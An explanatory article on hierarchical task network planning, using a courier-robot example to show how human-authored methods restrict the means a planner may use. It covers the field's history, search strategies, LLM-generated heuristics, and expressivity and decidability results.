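# Hierarchical task network planning as human-authored control over how goals are pursued

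## What is a hierarchical task network, and how does it differ from a goal?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before carrying it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation and the available actions, and searches for a combination of actions that serves an objective. In classical planning, the most basic form, the objective is a goal, which is a condition that the world should satisfy at the end, and any sequence of actions that achieves it is acceptable. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning replaces the goal with a task to carry out. People write methods, which are rules for breaking a task into smaller tasks, and the planner may return only plans that it can build from those methods. The people who write the methods therefore control how the work is done as well as the result.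 *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (Bercher, Alford and Höller, 2019) lists applications in robotics (including the Mars Exploration Rovers), web service composition, story generation, and assistants that give people step-by-step instructions.

Kvarnström (2018), in the lecture slides *Domain-Configurable Planning*, contrasts the goal at(TimesSquare) with the similar-sounding task travel-to(TimesSquare). A classical planner given the goal may use any actions that end with the traveller at Times Square. An HTN planner given the task has to fill in templates for travelling, such as a taxi to the airport followed by a flight to New York.

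### States, actions and goals

A state is the list of facts that are true at one moment. Planners usually treat any fact missing from the list as false. An action, also called a "primitive task" or "operator", is a step that the robot or other agent carrying out the plan can execute directly. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the step, and its effects are the facts it adds to or deletes from the state. The modeller decides how much one action covers. Kvarnström points out that flying from one city to another may be a single action for a passenger and a long series of steps for the pilot.

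Bercher and colleagues represent a state $s$ as a set of facts and an action as a triple $(pre, add, del)$ of such sets. The action is executable in $s$ if $pre \subseteq s$, and executing it produces the state $(s \setminus del) \cup add$.

Suppose a courier robot must bring a parcel from a depot, through a hall, into a locked lab. The hall has a guard and a desk with a visitors' register on it. At the start, the robot and the parcel are in the depot, a key card is on the desk, and the robot has no badge of its own. Ten actions are available.

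| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up | robot and parcel in depot | robot holds parcel; parcel no longer in depot |
| go-to-hall | robot in depot | robot in hall, no longer in depot |
| take-card | robot in hall, card on desk | robot has card; card no longer on desk |
| enter-with-card | robot in hall, robot has card | robot in lab, no longer in hall |
| swipe-badge | robot in hall, robot has badge | door open |
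| sign-register | robot in hall | robot's name in register |
| ask-guard | robot in hall | guard knows of the request |
| wait-for-guard | robot in hall, guard knows of the request | door open |
| enter-open-door | robot in hall, door open | robot in lab, no longer in hall |
| drop | robot in lab, robot holds parcel | parcel in lab; robot no longer holds it |

The goal is a set of facts that the final state must contain, here just "parcel in lab". The shortest classical plan has five actions: pick-up, go-to-hall, take-card, enter-with-card, drop. No plan can be shorter, because the robot has to fetch the parcel, cross to the hall, get through the door and put the parcel down, and each way through the door needs at least one preparatory step. A six-action plan asks the guard instead of taking the card (pick-up, go-to-hall, ask-guard, wait-for-guard, enter-open-door, drop), but it skips the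 register.

Both sequences solve the problem, and so do infinitely many others, since the robot could sign the register any number of times along the way. The goal gives no basis for choosing among them. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will have the robot take the guard's card, and the model in the table allows this because it includes no fact that forbids the robot from taking the card.

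### Tasks, methods and networks

A compound task, such as "deliver the parcel", is one that no one can execute directly. It has no effects of its own and stands for whatever its methods break it down into. A task network is a set of tasks, which may be compound tasks or actions, with constraints on their order. The order may be partial, so two tasks without a constraint between them can run in either order or interleave. A method pairs one compound task with one task network to specify that the network is an acceptable way to carry out the task. A compound task may have several methods.

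Many planners also let the author attach preconditions to a method, so that it applies only in certain states. Nau, Au and colleagues (2003) describe SHOP2, an HTN planner in which a method can list several alternatives that the planner treats like an if-then-else. They compare methods to the "standard operating procedures" that people would normally follow in a domain.

The courier's author writes down two compound tasks and three ways of breaking them down:

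- deliver becomes pick-up, go-to-hall, be-admitted, drop;
- be-admitted, if the robot has its own badge, becomes swipe-badge, enter-open-door;
- be-admitted, otherwise, becomes sign-register, ask-guard, wait-for-guard, enter-open-door.

Each list fixes the order of its steps. Planning starts from an initial task network, which here contains the single task deliver, and proceeds by decomposition: the planner removes a compound task from the network and puts the subtasks of one of its methods in its place. The new subtasks inherit the old task's position, so whatever had to come before be-admitted now has to come before every step of the admission procedure. The robot has no badge, so only one of the two methods for be-admitted applies, and after two decompositions only actions remain. The record of which method the planner used for each task is the decomposition tree:

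```
deliver
├── pick-up
├── go-to-hall
├── be-admitted   (method for a robot without a badge)
│   ├── sign-register
│   ├── ask-guard
│   ├── wait-for-guard
│   └── enter-open-door
└── drop
```

Reading the actions from top to bottom gives the only plan, which has seven steps. If the robot had a badge, it would also have only one plan, with five steps: pick-up, go-to-hall, swipe-badge, enter-open-door, drop.

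Usually the planner has more left to decide. *HDDL* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2020) works through a similar delivery domain, in which the domain's author fixes the outline (get to the package, pick it up, get to the destination, drop it) and gives three methods for getting to a place. The first does nothing, for a truck that is already there. The second drives along a direct road. The third gets to some intermediate location and then drives on from it. Because the third method contains the very task it breaks down, it can produce routes of any length, and the planner has to search for one that the roads allow.

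### Two criteria for a plan

Stated side by side, the two kinds of planning share their first requirement and part ways at the second.

| | Classical planning | HTN planning |
|---|---|---|
| The planner receives | initial state, actions, goal | initial state, actions, methods, initial task network |
| Every plan must be | executable from the initial state | executable from the initial state |
| Every plan must also | end in a state that contains all the goal facts | come from the initial task network by decomposition, with no compound task left over |

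The final state does not appear in the right-hand column. Höller and colleagues remark that it makes perfect sense to give an HTN planner no goal formula. Their language allows a goal formula as an option, mostly to stay close to classical planning notation. If one is included, a plan must satisfy it as well as the other two conditions.

The action take-card is executable as soon as the robot reaches the hall, and it would shorten the plan by two steps. But a plan may contain only actions that decomposition puts there, and take-card is in none of the author's three lists, so the planner excludes the card without comparing it with the guard. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) describes this restriction as a benefit because it lets the user rule out undesirable sequences of actions that would still make the goal true. In the paper's example, a traveller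 without a driver's licence wants to be in New York. Learning to drive and getting a licence would solve the problem, but a user who finds that unacceptable can write the method for driving so that it applies only to someone who already holds a licence.

The register is the reverse case. No action in the table has "robot's name in register" among its preconditions, and the goal does not mention it either, so a classical planner looking for the shortest plan will never include sign-register. The HTN planner has to include it, because the only applicable method for be-admitted lists it. Bercher and colleagues describe this with a phrase from the planning researcher Robert Goldman, saying that the hierarchy puts steps into a plan "just because I say so". They also report his argument that an author might want this because a doctor, for example, may know that a certain course of treatment leads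 to a good outcome without being able to model the causes. A method can hold the recipe without the explanation. The drawback is that the model leaves out the reason for the step, so the courier's methods don't show whether the fire brigade relies on the signature or nobody has read it in years.

In *Delete- and Ordering-Relaxation Heuristics for HTN Planning*, Höller, Bercher and Behnke (2020) similarly separate the effects of the hierarchy: it supplies the objective, forces actions into the plan, and keeps out actions that no decomposition introduced.

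### Would a more detailed goal do the same?

Adding conditions to the classical goal only partly solves the problem. If the goal becomes "parcel in lab and robot's name in register", the shortest plan is pick-up, go-to-hall, sign-register, take-card, enter-with-card, drop, so the robot signs in but still takes the card. Adding "card on desk" to the goal rules out that plan, since no action puts the card back, and the shortest plans now consist of the seven actions the author wanted. Their order still isn't fixed, because the robot may sign before asking the guard, after asking, or after the door has opened. The fix also depends on what else the robot can do. If it could leave the lab and return the card, a plan that borrows the card would satisfy the goal in eight steps.

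A modeller who kept going could get there. For instance, making the signature a precondition of ask-guard settles the order. In a domain this small, methods mostly offer the author convenience, and some researchers have taken that view of HTN planning in general. Erol and colleagues report that others had dismissed compound tasks as "mere efficiency hacks". They also describe a school of thought that kept only methods for achieving goals and treated them as hints about where to search. They call the latter view coherent but restrictive, and offer two kinds of reply.

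One informal argument is that some tasks have no matching goal. Building a house is different from having one, because a person can have a house by buying it. A round trip to New York ends where it began, so someone who stays home already satisfies a goal that describes only the final state.

The formal reply is that HTN planning can define sets of plans that no classical planning problem can, as Erol and colleagues proved. A classical problem has a fixed, finite number of possible states, so a machine with that many states can check whether a sequence of actions is a plan. Now suppose a compound task has two methods, one that does nothing and one that opens a gate, repeats the task and then closes a gate. Its plans consist of any number of openings followed by exactly as many closings, and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot keep count once the number is large enough. So no classical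 problem has exactly these plans, however the modeller words the goal. I'm less sure how much this matters in practice, since many useful method libraries, including the courier's, never need to count. I put more weight on the examples of the house and the round trip, where the person giving the order cares about the activity itself.

### Where the idea came from

The first HTN planner was NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti built at SRI and described in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (1975). It was part of a project for a computer consultant that would guide an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor (Tate, 1976), so from the outset the hierarchy served to explain work to a person at a suitable level of detail. Austin Tate then built NONLIN in Edinburgh to automate the drafting of project plans, with house building as an example. His *Generating Project Networks*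 (1977) already distinguished a goal node, which the planner can leave alone if its condition holds, from an action node, which is "a command to do something" whatever the state of the world. NONLIN also kept its alternatives open, whereas NOAH committed to one choice for good. For almost twenty years HTN planning existed mainly as working programs, until Erol and colleagues supplied the formal semantics in 1994. SHOP followed in 1999. The judges at the 2000 planning competition disqualified it from two domains because its team had made mistakes in writing them by hand and SHOP returned incorrect plans for some problems. Its successor, SHOP2, won one of two awards for distinguished performance in 2002. Each system still had its own input language, which made comparison tedious, so Höller and colleagues proposed a common one, HDDL (Hierarchical Domain Definition Language). It became the standard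 input for the first hierarchical track of the International Planning Competition in 2020, for which Pellier and Fiorino (2021), in *From Classical to Hierarchical*, describe a set of benchmark domains adapted from classical planning.

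## How does the planner choose among authored methods?

The planners of the SHOP family work through the tasks in the order in which the robot will later carry them out. As Nau and colleagues point out, the planner therefore knows the current state at every step of planning, and it can check a precondition by looking up the facts. For tasks in a fixed order, the procedure fits in a few lines:

```
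plan(state, tasks):
    if tasks is empty: return the empty plan
    t = the first task;  rest = the tasks after it
    if t is an action:
        if t's preconditions do not hold in state: return failure
        p = plan(state after t, rest)
        if p is failure: return failure
        return t followed by p
    for each method m of t, in the order the author wrote them:
        if m's preconditions hold in state:
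            p = plan(state, subtasks of m followed by rest)
            if p is not failure: return p
    return failure
```

The loop at the end does the backtracking. If a method leads to a dead end at any later point, the planner returns to the state it was in before it chose that method and tries the next one. The planner does all of this in its model before the robot moves, so abandoning a method uses only computing time.

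The courier has two methods for be-admitted. The badge method is for a robot with its own badge, and the register method is for any other robot. The procedure starts from the single task deliver and runs as follows.

| First task | What the planner does | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| deliver | applies the only method | pick-up, go-to-hall, be-admitted, drop |
| pick-up | adds it to the plan; the robot now holds the parcel | go-to-hall, be-admitted, drop |
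| go-to-hall | adds it to the plan; the robot is now in the hall | be-admitted, drop |
| be-admitted | skips the badge method, since the robot has no badge, and applies the register method | sign-register, ask-guard, wait-for-guard, enter-open-door, drop |
| the remaining five actions | adds each in turn, since its preconditions hold | none |

### What happens when the guard is away

Suppose the author adds the fact "guard at desk", which the model has left implicit so far, and makes it a precondition of ask-guard. If the initial state includes that fact, the trace stays the same. If not, the planner gets as far as sign-register and then can't apply ask-guard. It backtracks to be-admitted, where the badge method still doesn't apply and no other method remains. It backtracks again to deliver, which has only one method, and reports failure.

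A classical planner with the same ten actions returns the same five-action plan as before, in which the robot takes the card, because none of those actions depends on the guard. The HTN planner can't use that route, since no method contains take-card. (Some variants let the planner insert actions of its own, which would rescue this plan if the model had, say, an action for paging the guard.)

Nau and colleagues report a proof that, for a large class of problems, SHOP2's procedure will produce a correct plan whenever the methods and actions can generate one. In the courier's case the search is small enough to exhaust, so "failure" means that the author's methods allow no plan in this state, though the parcel might still be able to reach the lab some other way. Whether failure is the right outcome depends on what the author would have wanted with nobody at the desk, which the methods don't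 specify.

### What the planner still decides

The courier is an extreme case because at most one method ever applies. Nau and colleagues list the main choices that larger method libraries leave open: which method to use for a task, which objects to assign to the method's parameters, and how to order its subtasks.

Parameters often cause most of the branching. In a simplified air-travel domain from the 2002 planning competition, the method for transporting a person begins by selecting a plane. The author doesn't specify which one, so the planner tries a plane that satisfies the preconditions and tries another if the plan fails. SHOP2 lets the author rank the candidates with sort-by, for instance by the fuel each plane would burn to reach the passenger. Nau and colleagues say this greedy rule can't guarantee an optimal plan, but that with suitable heuristics it gave them near-optimal ones.

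In JSHOP2, the Java version of SHOP2, an author can mark a precondition so that the planner considers only the first set of objects that satisfies it, even if that set doesn't lead to a plan (Ilghami, 2006, *Documentation for JSHOP2*). Sorting only changes the order in which the planner considers plans, but this marking removes plans altogether, so it is one of the author's restrictions even though it looks like a search setting.

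When subtasks are only partially ordered, the planner can order them in more than one way. If the courier's author required only that sign-register come before enter-open-door, the robot could sign at any of three points before it enters the lab, and all three plans would be acceptable. *HTN Representation and Planning* (Nau, 2025) gives a similar dockyard example, in which a crane can load a container only after the crane has picked it up and a robot has driven to the dock. Those two steps can happen in either order, which gives two plans.

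Interleaving can also cause the planner to assign the same resource twice. Nau and colleagues consider two packages and two trucks, where the method for each package looks for a free truck. If the planner chose truck 1 for the first package and turned to the second before reserving it, it could choose truck 1 again. SHOP2 avoids this by always following a method with one of that method's own subtasks. The reservation therefore happens in the same state as the check, and the second package gets truck 2. Method authors can also prevent interleaving at a particular point by marking a subtask as immediate.

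### The order of methods as an unstated preference

In the formal definition, the choice among applicable methods is nondeterministic, so all that matters is whether some choice leads to a plan. Working planners need a rule for choosing. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) notes that SHOP2 and another planner, SIADEX, list the alternative ways of doing a task inside one construct and take the first one whose conditions hold. The order in which the author writes the alternatives therefore affects the planner's behaviour, and how it does so depends on a detail of the notation.

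According to Ilghami's documentation, the planner considers a later alternative within a single method only if it can't satisfy the preconditions of any earlier one, but all separate methods for the same task "may be considered regardless of order". A planner that runs the procedure above will try separate methods in sequence, but it can fall back from one to the next.

Suppose the courier now has a badge, the guard is at the desk, and swipe-badge needs a working badge reader. The author could write be-admitted in three ways.

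| How the author writes be-admitted | Reader works | Reader is broken |
|---|---|---|
| badge method, otherwise register method | badge | failure |
| two separate methods, badge first | badge | register |
| two separate methods, register first | register | register |

In the top row, the robot is stuck at a broken reader with the guard a few metres away, because owning a badge rules out the register method. The lower two rows permit exactly the same plans, but in the last row the robot asks the guard to open the door every day even though it has a working badge. Nobody wrote down a preference for the badge or the guard, and a reviewer who read the two methods as a list of acceptable procedures would have no reason to notice the difference.

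Authors rely on the order of methods. The *SHOP3 Manual*, which documents the current version of the planner, warns against a randomised search mode because normal SHOP3 domains have "order-dependent semantics". But method order determines which plan is preferred only under some search settings. The manual also describes an option that returns the plan with the lowest total cost. If each action costs one unit, that option returns the five-step badge plan whichever method comes first.

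The order of methods can also determine whether the planner finds a plan. In the HDDL paper's truck domain, if roads run both ways, a depth-first planner that always tried the method with an intermediate location first could keep picking such locations forever without adding a drive. SHOP3 offers iterative deepening as a remedy, searching to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on. According to its manual, the planner terminates in some domains only with this kind of search.

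### Planners that bring their own guidance

*A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* calls planners "domain-configurable" if they rely on the author's hierarchy for advice about where to search. SHOP2, one such planner, solved 899 of 904 problems in the 2002 competition, more than any other entrant. Nau and colleagues think that domain knowledge probably let it and the other hand-tailored planners find solutions with little backtracking. They had also put so much effort into SHOP2's methods that adding an automatic search for lower-cost plans brought no significant gain.

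Newer planners take the methods as given and guide the search themselves. One approach uses a heuristic, a function that estimates how much work remains from a given point, or node, in the search, so that the planner can explore promising nodes first. In HTN planning, a node consists of a state and the tasks still to do. A simple heuristic adds up the least work needed to decompose each remaining task. Another counts landmarks, which are facts or tasks that every solution must include, that the plan hasn't reached yet. PANDA, the strongest planner of this kind, turns the current node into a classical planning problem and uses a classical planning heuristic to estimate the remaining work.

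Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that HyperTensioN won the first hierarchical planning competition track in 2020 with fast recursive search and no heuristic, though few heuristic planners of this type competed that year. In 2023, planners built on PANDA's heuristics won every track for totally ordered problems.

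Another approach is to translate the problem into a formula of propositional logic and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true or false values that make the formula true. The variables stand for statements such as "the planner uses the register method for be-admitted", and the formula encodes the rules of decomposition and of executable actions, usually up to some maximum depth. Any solution corresponds to a plan. *Tracking Branches in Trees* presents the first translation that covers all propositional HTN problems. Among the earlier translations it discusses, one could not handle methods that call themselves and another could not handle partially ordered subtasks.

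Both kinds of planner treat the methods as a set, so their order in the file does not set a preference, though it might settle a tie. An author who moves a library from SHOP2 to one of these planners loses any preference expressed only by order, unless they write it into the preconditions. In Ilghami's example, "eat with a fork, else with a spoon" is equivalent to two separate methods, provided the spoon method explicitly requires that there is no fork. Such a precondition also prevents the planner from falling back on the spoon method if the fork method fails, as in the top row of the table above.

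### Heuristics written by language models

Meneguzzi and colleagues asked whether large language models can write the guidance. For each planning domain, they gave a model the domain file, the smallest and largest problems, and a working heuristic from a different domain. The model had to identify the domain's bottleneck, then write a Python function that estimates the number of actions remaining. They generated a batch of candidates per model and domain, ran each on the smallest problem for up to a minute, and kept the one that examined the fewest nodes. They tested nine models on seven totally ordered domains with 180 problems, allowing 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. Most runs used Pytrich, a planner written in Python, so that only the heuristic would vary.

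| System | Problems solved (of 180) |
|---|---|
| Pytrich, landmark counting | 130 |
| Pytrich, cheapest decomposition | 132 |
| Pytrich, generated heuristics, model and search algorithm fixed in advance | 143 |
| PANDA, best configuration | 153 |
| Pytrich, generated heuristics, best result on each problem | 155 |

The 155 is an upper bound, because the model, heuristic and search algorithm were chosen for each problem after the results were known. The 143 is closer to what a user could get. It was calculated with one model and one search algorithm per domain, fixed beforehand, but still with the best of that model's candidates on each problem. The older heuristics and PANDA, though, got the best of three search algorithms each time. On the problems both solved, the fixed configuration examined about as many nodes as the cheapest-decomposition heuristic. Its advantage came from larger problems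 that the older heuristic couldn't finish. This is reasonable evidence for a gain inside Pytrich, but there is no evidence here that generated heuristics beat PANDA in practice.

Only 482 of the 928 candidates solved at least one problem, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced nothing that ran in five of the six domains they were tested on. In a crate-moving domain called Depots, 44 candidates gave the planner no guidance, mostly because they tried to read data that Pytrich doesn't store. With each of these 44, the planner examined the same nodes and solved the same 17 of the 30 problems.

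Those broken candidates could not make the planner return a forbidden plan. Pytrich creates new nodes only by applying an action or an authored method, and the heuristic only assigns each node a number. Meneguzzi and colleagues add that Pytrich never discards a node because of its number, so a bad estimate slows the search without ruling out any solution. A planner that did discard nodes because of wrong estimates could miss permitted plans, but it still could not return forbidden ones. If a language model wrote a heuristic for the courier, a bad heuristic could only slow the search, because take-card appears in no method and the heuristic cannot add it to one.

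A heuristic does influence which of the permitted plans the planner returns, and whether it returns one before time or memory runs out. On the 143 problems that both the best generated heuristics and PANDA's solved, the generated ones led to shorter plans on 43, equally long plans on 97 and longer plans on 3. The extent of this influence depends on the methods. In the Towers domain at most one method applies in any state, as with the courier, and the researchers conclude that no heuristic can matter there. In Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain where many shot glasses are interchangeable, the best generated heuristics typically examined about a fiftieth as many nodes as the cheapest-decomposition heuristic. If the courier's author leaves both the badge and the guard open to a robot that has a badge, the choice between them falls to the person or program that wrote the heuristic.

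## How far do authored methods restrict the means?

The courier never takes the guard's card because no method contains take-card. An author who cares only about the card has three options that take less work than writing methods: delete the action, penalize it, or state a condition that must hold throughout the plan. These options and authored methods differ most when the author has overlooked something.

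### Four ways to protect the card

Deleting take-card from the model removes the five-action plan. A planner that looks for the shortest plan then returns the six-action one, in which the robot asks the guard, waits, and walks past the register. A prohibition covers only the actions the author names and can't require the robot to do anything. It also applies to every task, so the guard can no longer send the robot to fetch the card.

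A cost leaves the action available but makes it unattractive. Suppose every action costs 1 except take-card, which costs $c$. The card plan costs $4 + c$ and the guard plan costs 6, so a planner that minimises total cost avoids taking the card if $c$ is greater than 2. If the author later decides that waiting for the guard should cost 10, the guard plan costs 15, and the robot takes the card again unless $c$ is greater than 11. The author therefore has to foresee both the bad action and the costs of its alternatives. If the guard is away, only the card plan is left, and the planner will choose it at any finite cost. That is fine if taking the card is only a nuisance, but not if it must never happen. A negative cost for sign-register doesn't solve the register problem either, because the robot could keep lowering its total cost by signing repeatedly.

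A condition on the whole plan restricts the states that the plan passes through. TLPlan, a planner by Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza, accepts these conditions as temporal logic formulas, with operators such as "always" and "until", and abandons any partial plan that violates one. "The card is always on the desk" rules out take-card and any other action that moves the card, including actions added to the model later. It also rules out borrowing the card and returning it, which a condition on the final state allows. Adding the rule that the guard knows of no request until the robot's name is in the register makes the author's seven-action plan the shortest one allowed.

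The method author writes down the acceptable procedures instead. To see how an oversight affects each of the four approaches, suppose someone adds an eleventh action, slip-in, which takes the robot from the hall into the lab behind a member of staff.

| What the author writes | Guard at desk | Guard away | Guard at desk, slip-in added |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-card deleted | guard plan, no signature | no plan | slips in |
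| high cost on take-card | guard plan, no signature | takes the card | slips in |
| "card always on desk" | guard plan, no signature | no plan | slips in |
| the courier's methods | signs, then asks the guard | no plan | signs, then asks the guard |

The first three rows assume a planner that returns the shortest or lowest-cost plan. The author of the temporal rules can respond to slip-in with another rule, such as one requiring that the guard know of the request whenever the robot is in the lab. The robot then signs, asks the guard and slips in without waiting for an answer, which is one action shorter than the proper procedure. An author using prohibitions, costs and rules has to foresee how a plan could go wrong, while an author using methods has to foresee how it could go right, so an omitted method makes the robot miss a good route rather than take a bad one. If the eleventh action were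 ringing a doorbell that the lab had installed for couriers, the robot would not use it until someone wrote a method for it.

In *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994), a method's author can combine the tasks in a task network with a constraint that a fact must stay true between two of them. The paper's method for moving one block onto another first clears both blocks and then requires them to stay clear until the move. A list of steps alone can't guarantee this, because steps from an unrelated task may fall in between. Many later formalisms leave such constraints out.

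### Which sets of plans can methods define?

A set of plans is easier to classify if each action is treated as a letter. A plan is then a string, the set of all plans for a problem is a formal language, and a method works much like a grammar rule that replaces one symbol with several. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2014) used this idea in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* to place planning problems in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise their strings. A machine needs only a fixed amount of memory for a regular language. It also needs a stack for a context-free language, which is a pile of tokens from which it can remove only the top one. It may need memory that grows in proportion to the length of the string for a context-sensitive language.

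Their proofs rest on a simple identity:

$$\text{plans} = (\text{sequences the methods generate}) \cap (\text{executable sequences})$$

The first set does not depend on preconditions or effects, and the second does not depend on the methods. Adding slip-in to the model enlarges only the second set. No sequence in the first set contains slip-in, so the plans stay the same. Adding a method can add plans but cannot remove any.

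A 2016 paper by the same group, *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*, completed the classification.

| Kind of problem | Sets of plans it can define |
|---|---|
| Classical planning | some of the regular languages |
| Classical planning with conditional effects | exactly the regular languages |
| HTN without recursion | exactly the finite languages |
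| HTN with every method totally ordered | exactly the context-free languages |
| HTN with partial order | all the context-free languages and some, but not all, of the other context-sensitive ones |

Classical planning without conditional effects, which occur only if some fact holds when the action runs, can't express some ordinary instructions. Suppose the lab wants the robot to sign the register twice in a row, once for itself and once for the parcel. The second sign-register adds and deletes the same facts as the first, so it doesn't change the state. If a plan with both signatures reaches the goal, the same plan with one removed reaches it too. No goal can therefore require both signatures, but a method can, by listing the action twice.

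The 2016 paper also has an example with three actions that may occur in any order except a then b then c. Each action comes last in some permitted order, so none of them deletes a goal fact. Comparing the permitted orders in a similar way shows that a and b leave the preconditions of the later actions intact. The excluded order is therefore executable and reaches the goal, so a classical planner must accept it. An HTN author can exclude it by writing five methods, one for each permitted order.

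A modeller can get around both limits by splitting one action into several with different names, such as first-signature and second-signature. Höller and colleagues don't count this, because the plans would then use different letters. If they allowed renaming afterwards, several of their classes would collapse into one. So for procedures of this kind, methods mostly keep the model uncluttered.

Renaming doesn't help with procedures that require unlimited counting, such as the gate that must close as often as it opens. With the same pair of methods, a receptionist could sign visitors in (A) and out (B), and the plans would be the empty plan, AB, AABB and so on. If the author removes the ordering from the recursive method, the plans are all sequences with equal numbers of A and B steps, such as ABBA. A machine with a fixed memory can't recognise either set, so classical planning and the usual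 kind of temporal rules can't define them.

Both of these sets are context-free. To get beyond context-free sets, Höller and colleagues combine two such tasks with no order between them. One produces equal numbers of A and B steps, and the other produces equal numbers of C and D steps, where C might be handing out a locker key and D collecting one. A machine with a stack can handle the first task alone by adding a token for every A and removing one for every B. But if the plan runs through its A steps, then its C steps, then its B steps, the tokens for A lie underneath the tokens for C when the machine has to remove them. The proof shows that no other way of using a single stack works either. Since the actions in this example have no preconditions or effects, the extra power comes entirely from the planner's freedom to interleave the two tasks.

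Methods also have limits, and the 2014 paper gives the example that no set of methods can define the plans whose length is a prime number. That limit is unlikely to matter to anyone, and I suspect that being unable to count without limit often doesn't matter either. If the building holds at most twenty visitors, a modeller using classical planning can write a fact for each possible count.

### When can a planner tell that there is no plan?

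Erol and colleagues proved that when tasks can be interleaved, plan existence is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every HTN problem whether it has a plan. They did this by reducing to planning the known undecidable problem of whether two context-free grammars generate any string in common.

Tang and Bercher (2026) give a compact version of the construction in *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*. It uses two compound tasks with no order between them. The first task's methods produce strings of "call" actions according to one grammar, and the second task's methods produce strings of "answer" actions according to the other. A call can run only after the previous call has been answered, and only an answer with the same letter can follow it. Every executable plan therefore alternates calls with matching answers, so both tasks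 must produce the same string. A planner that could always determine whether such a plan exists could also solve the grammar problem.

A systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Someone waiting for an answer therefore can't always tell a slow search from a hopeless one. This undecidability doesn't weaken the author's control over the means, because any plan the planner returns still comes from the methods. Erol and colleagues found that plan existence can remain undecidable even when the methods and actions are fixed in advance and only the initial state and tasks vary.

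Authors can avoid the problem by restricting how they write methods. *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) works out how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists under combinations of such restrictions. The results for problems without variables are as follows.

| Where a task may reappear in its own decomposition | Total order | Partial order |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
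| only through the last subtask (tail recursion) | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| anywhere | EXPTIME | undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and classical planning without variables is among the hardest of them. EXPTIME allows exponential time, NEXPTIME allows exponential time plus the ability to guess correctly, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. The problem in each cell except the undecidable one is complete for its class, so the bounds are tight. Variables in the methods and actions usually make the problem exponentially harder, though the increase is often smaller if the methods mention no specific objects. The courier's methods have a total order and no recursion, so they fall into the easiest cell. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) proves that letting the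 planner add actions that no method called for also makes the problem decidable. However, this gives up part of the author's control.

Tang and Bercher looked for the exact point at which decidability fails. They started from regular HTN problems, in which the initial network and every method contain at most one compound task, and that task comes last. Deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete. It stays PSPACE-complete if the initial network may contain several compound tasks in any arrangement, or if the initial network keeps its restriction but some methods put their compound task first and others put it last. With both relaxations, the problem is undecidable, even if there are only two unordered initial tasks and every method is either empty or consists of one action and one compound task.

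The receptionist's two tasks, visitors and locker keys, show how an author might end up with this form. Each has a method that adds one step at the front and one at the back, and the two tasks have no order between them. That problem is easy, but a planner that accepts every library of this shape can't guarantee an answer. Tang and Bercher advise modellers to avoid the general form. They also found that the field had used two definitions of "regular". In 1994, Erol and colleagues only required the compound task to have a fixed order relative to every other task, so actions could come both before and after it. In a table note in the same work, they required the compound task to come last, and later papers adopted that version. The PSPACE result holds under both definitions, but under the older one the initial network must also obey the restriction.

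Decidable problems can still be slow to solve. Brand, Ganian and colleagues studied networks that contain only actions and have a fixed number of possible states in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*. Even there, plan existence is NP-hard if the network consists of many separate chains of steps, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of mutually unordered steps is bounded, not counting steps with no ordering constraints. Specifying the order of steps wherever it matters, and perhaps in some places where it doesn't, therefore helps an author get reliable answers.

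### A method that lets everything back in

The definition of an HTN does not require the methods to restrict anything. Tang and Bercher use a standard construction that turns any classical problem into an HTN problem. The HTN problem has a single compound task, which can be decomposed into nothing, or into any one action followed by the same task. These methods generate every possible sequence of actions, so the first set in the identity above excludes nothing. With the classical goal added as a final condition, the HTN problem has exactly the same plans as the classical one.

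The courier's author could carelessly bring this about by adding a third method for be-admitted to keep the robot from getting stuck in the hall. The method consists of the task do-anything, which has eleven methods. One is empty, and each of the others performs one of the ten actions and then do-anything again. When the guard is at the desk, a planner that tries methods in order still uses the register. When the guard is away, it backtracks to do-anything. If the empty method comes first and the others follow the order of the table of actions, the planner soon reaches take-card, then enter-with-card, and returns the five-action card plan. A planner that searches for the shortest plan would take the card every day.

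Few authors would write a task called do-anything that permits any sequence of actions, but a library of methods for achieving facts can have the same effect while looking sensible. Suppose one method gets the robot into the lab by getting the door open and walking through, another does so by getting hold of a card and using it, and a third gets hold of a card by taking the one on the desk. Each method is causally correct, and a reviewer checking them one at a time may find nothing wrong, but together they allow the robot to enter with the card from the desk, the plan the author wanted to prevent. HTN planning guarantees only that every plan comes from the methods, so the strength of the restriction depends on what they leave out.

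### Tasks that achieve nothing

A compound task has no effects of its own by default, so the planner cannot independently check whether a decomposition achieves what the task's name describes. If the courier's methods omitted drop, the planner would return a plan that ends with the robot standing in the lab, still holding the parcel. If the method for deliver were empty, the empty plan would be a correct solution. The name "deliver" matters to people who read the library, but the planner would work identically if the task were called x17.

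*A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* gives an example in which a plan's success depends on its methods. The task is to connect a Blu-ray player to a television. One method plugs the player in directly, and the other connects it through an intermediate device, which may itself need further connections. The model includes ports, plugs and their compatibility but no facts about the video signal. According to the survey, it doesn't need them because devices connected according to the methods will pass the signal along. Only the methods contain the author's knowledge of how signals travel. If the author left out a connection, the resulting plans would still satisfy every precondition, but the television would show no picture.

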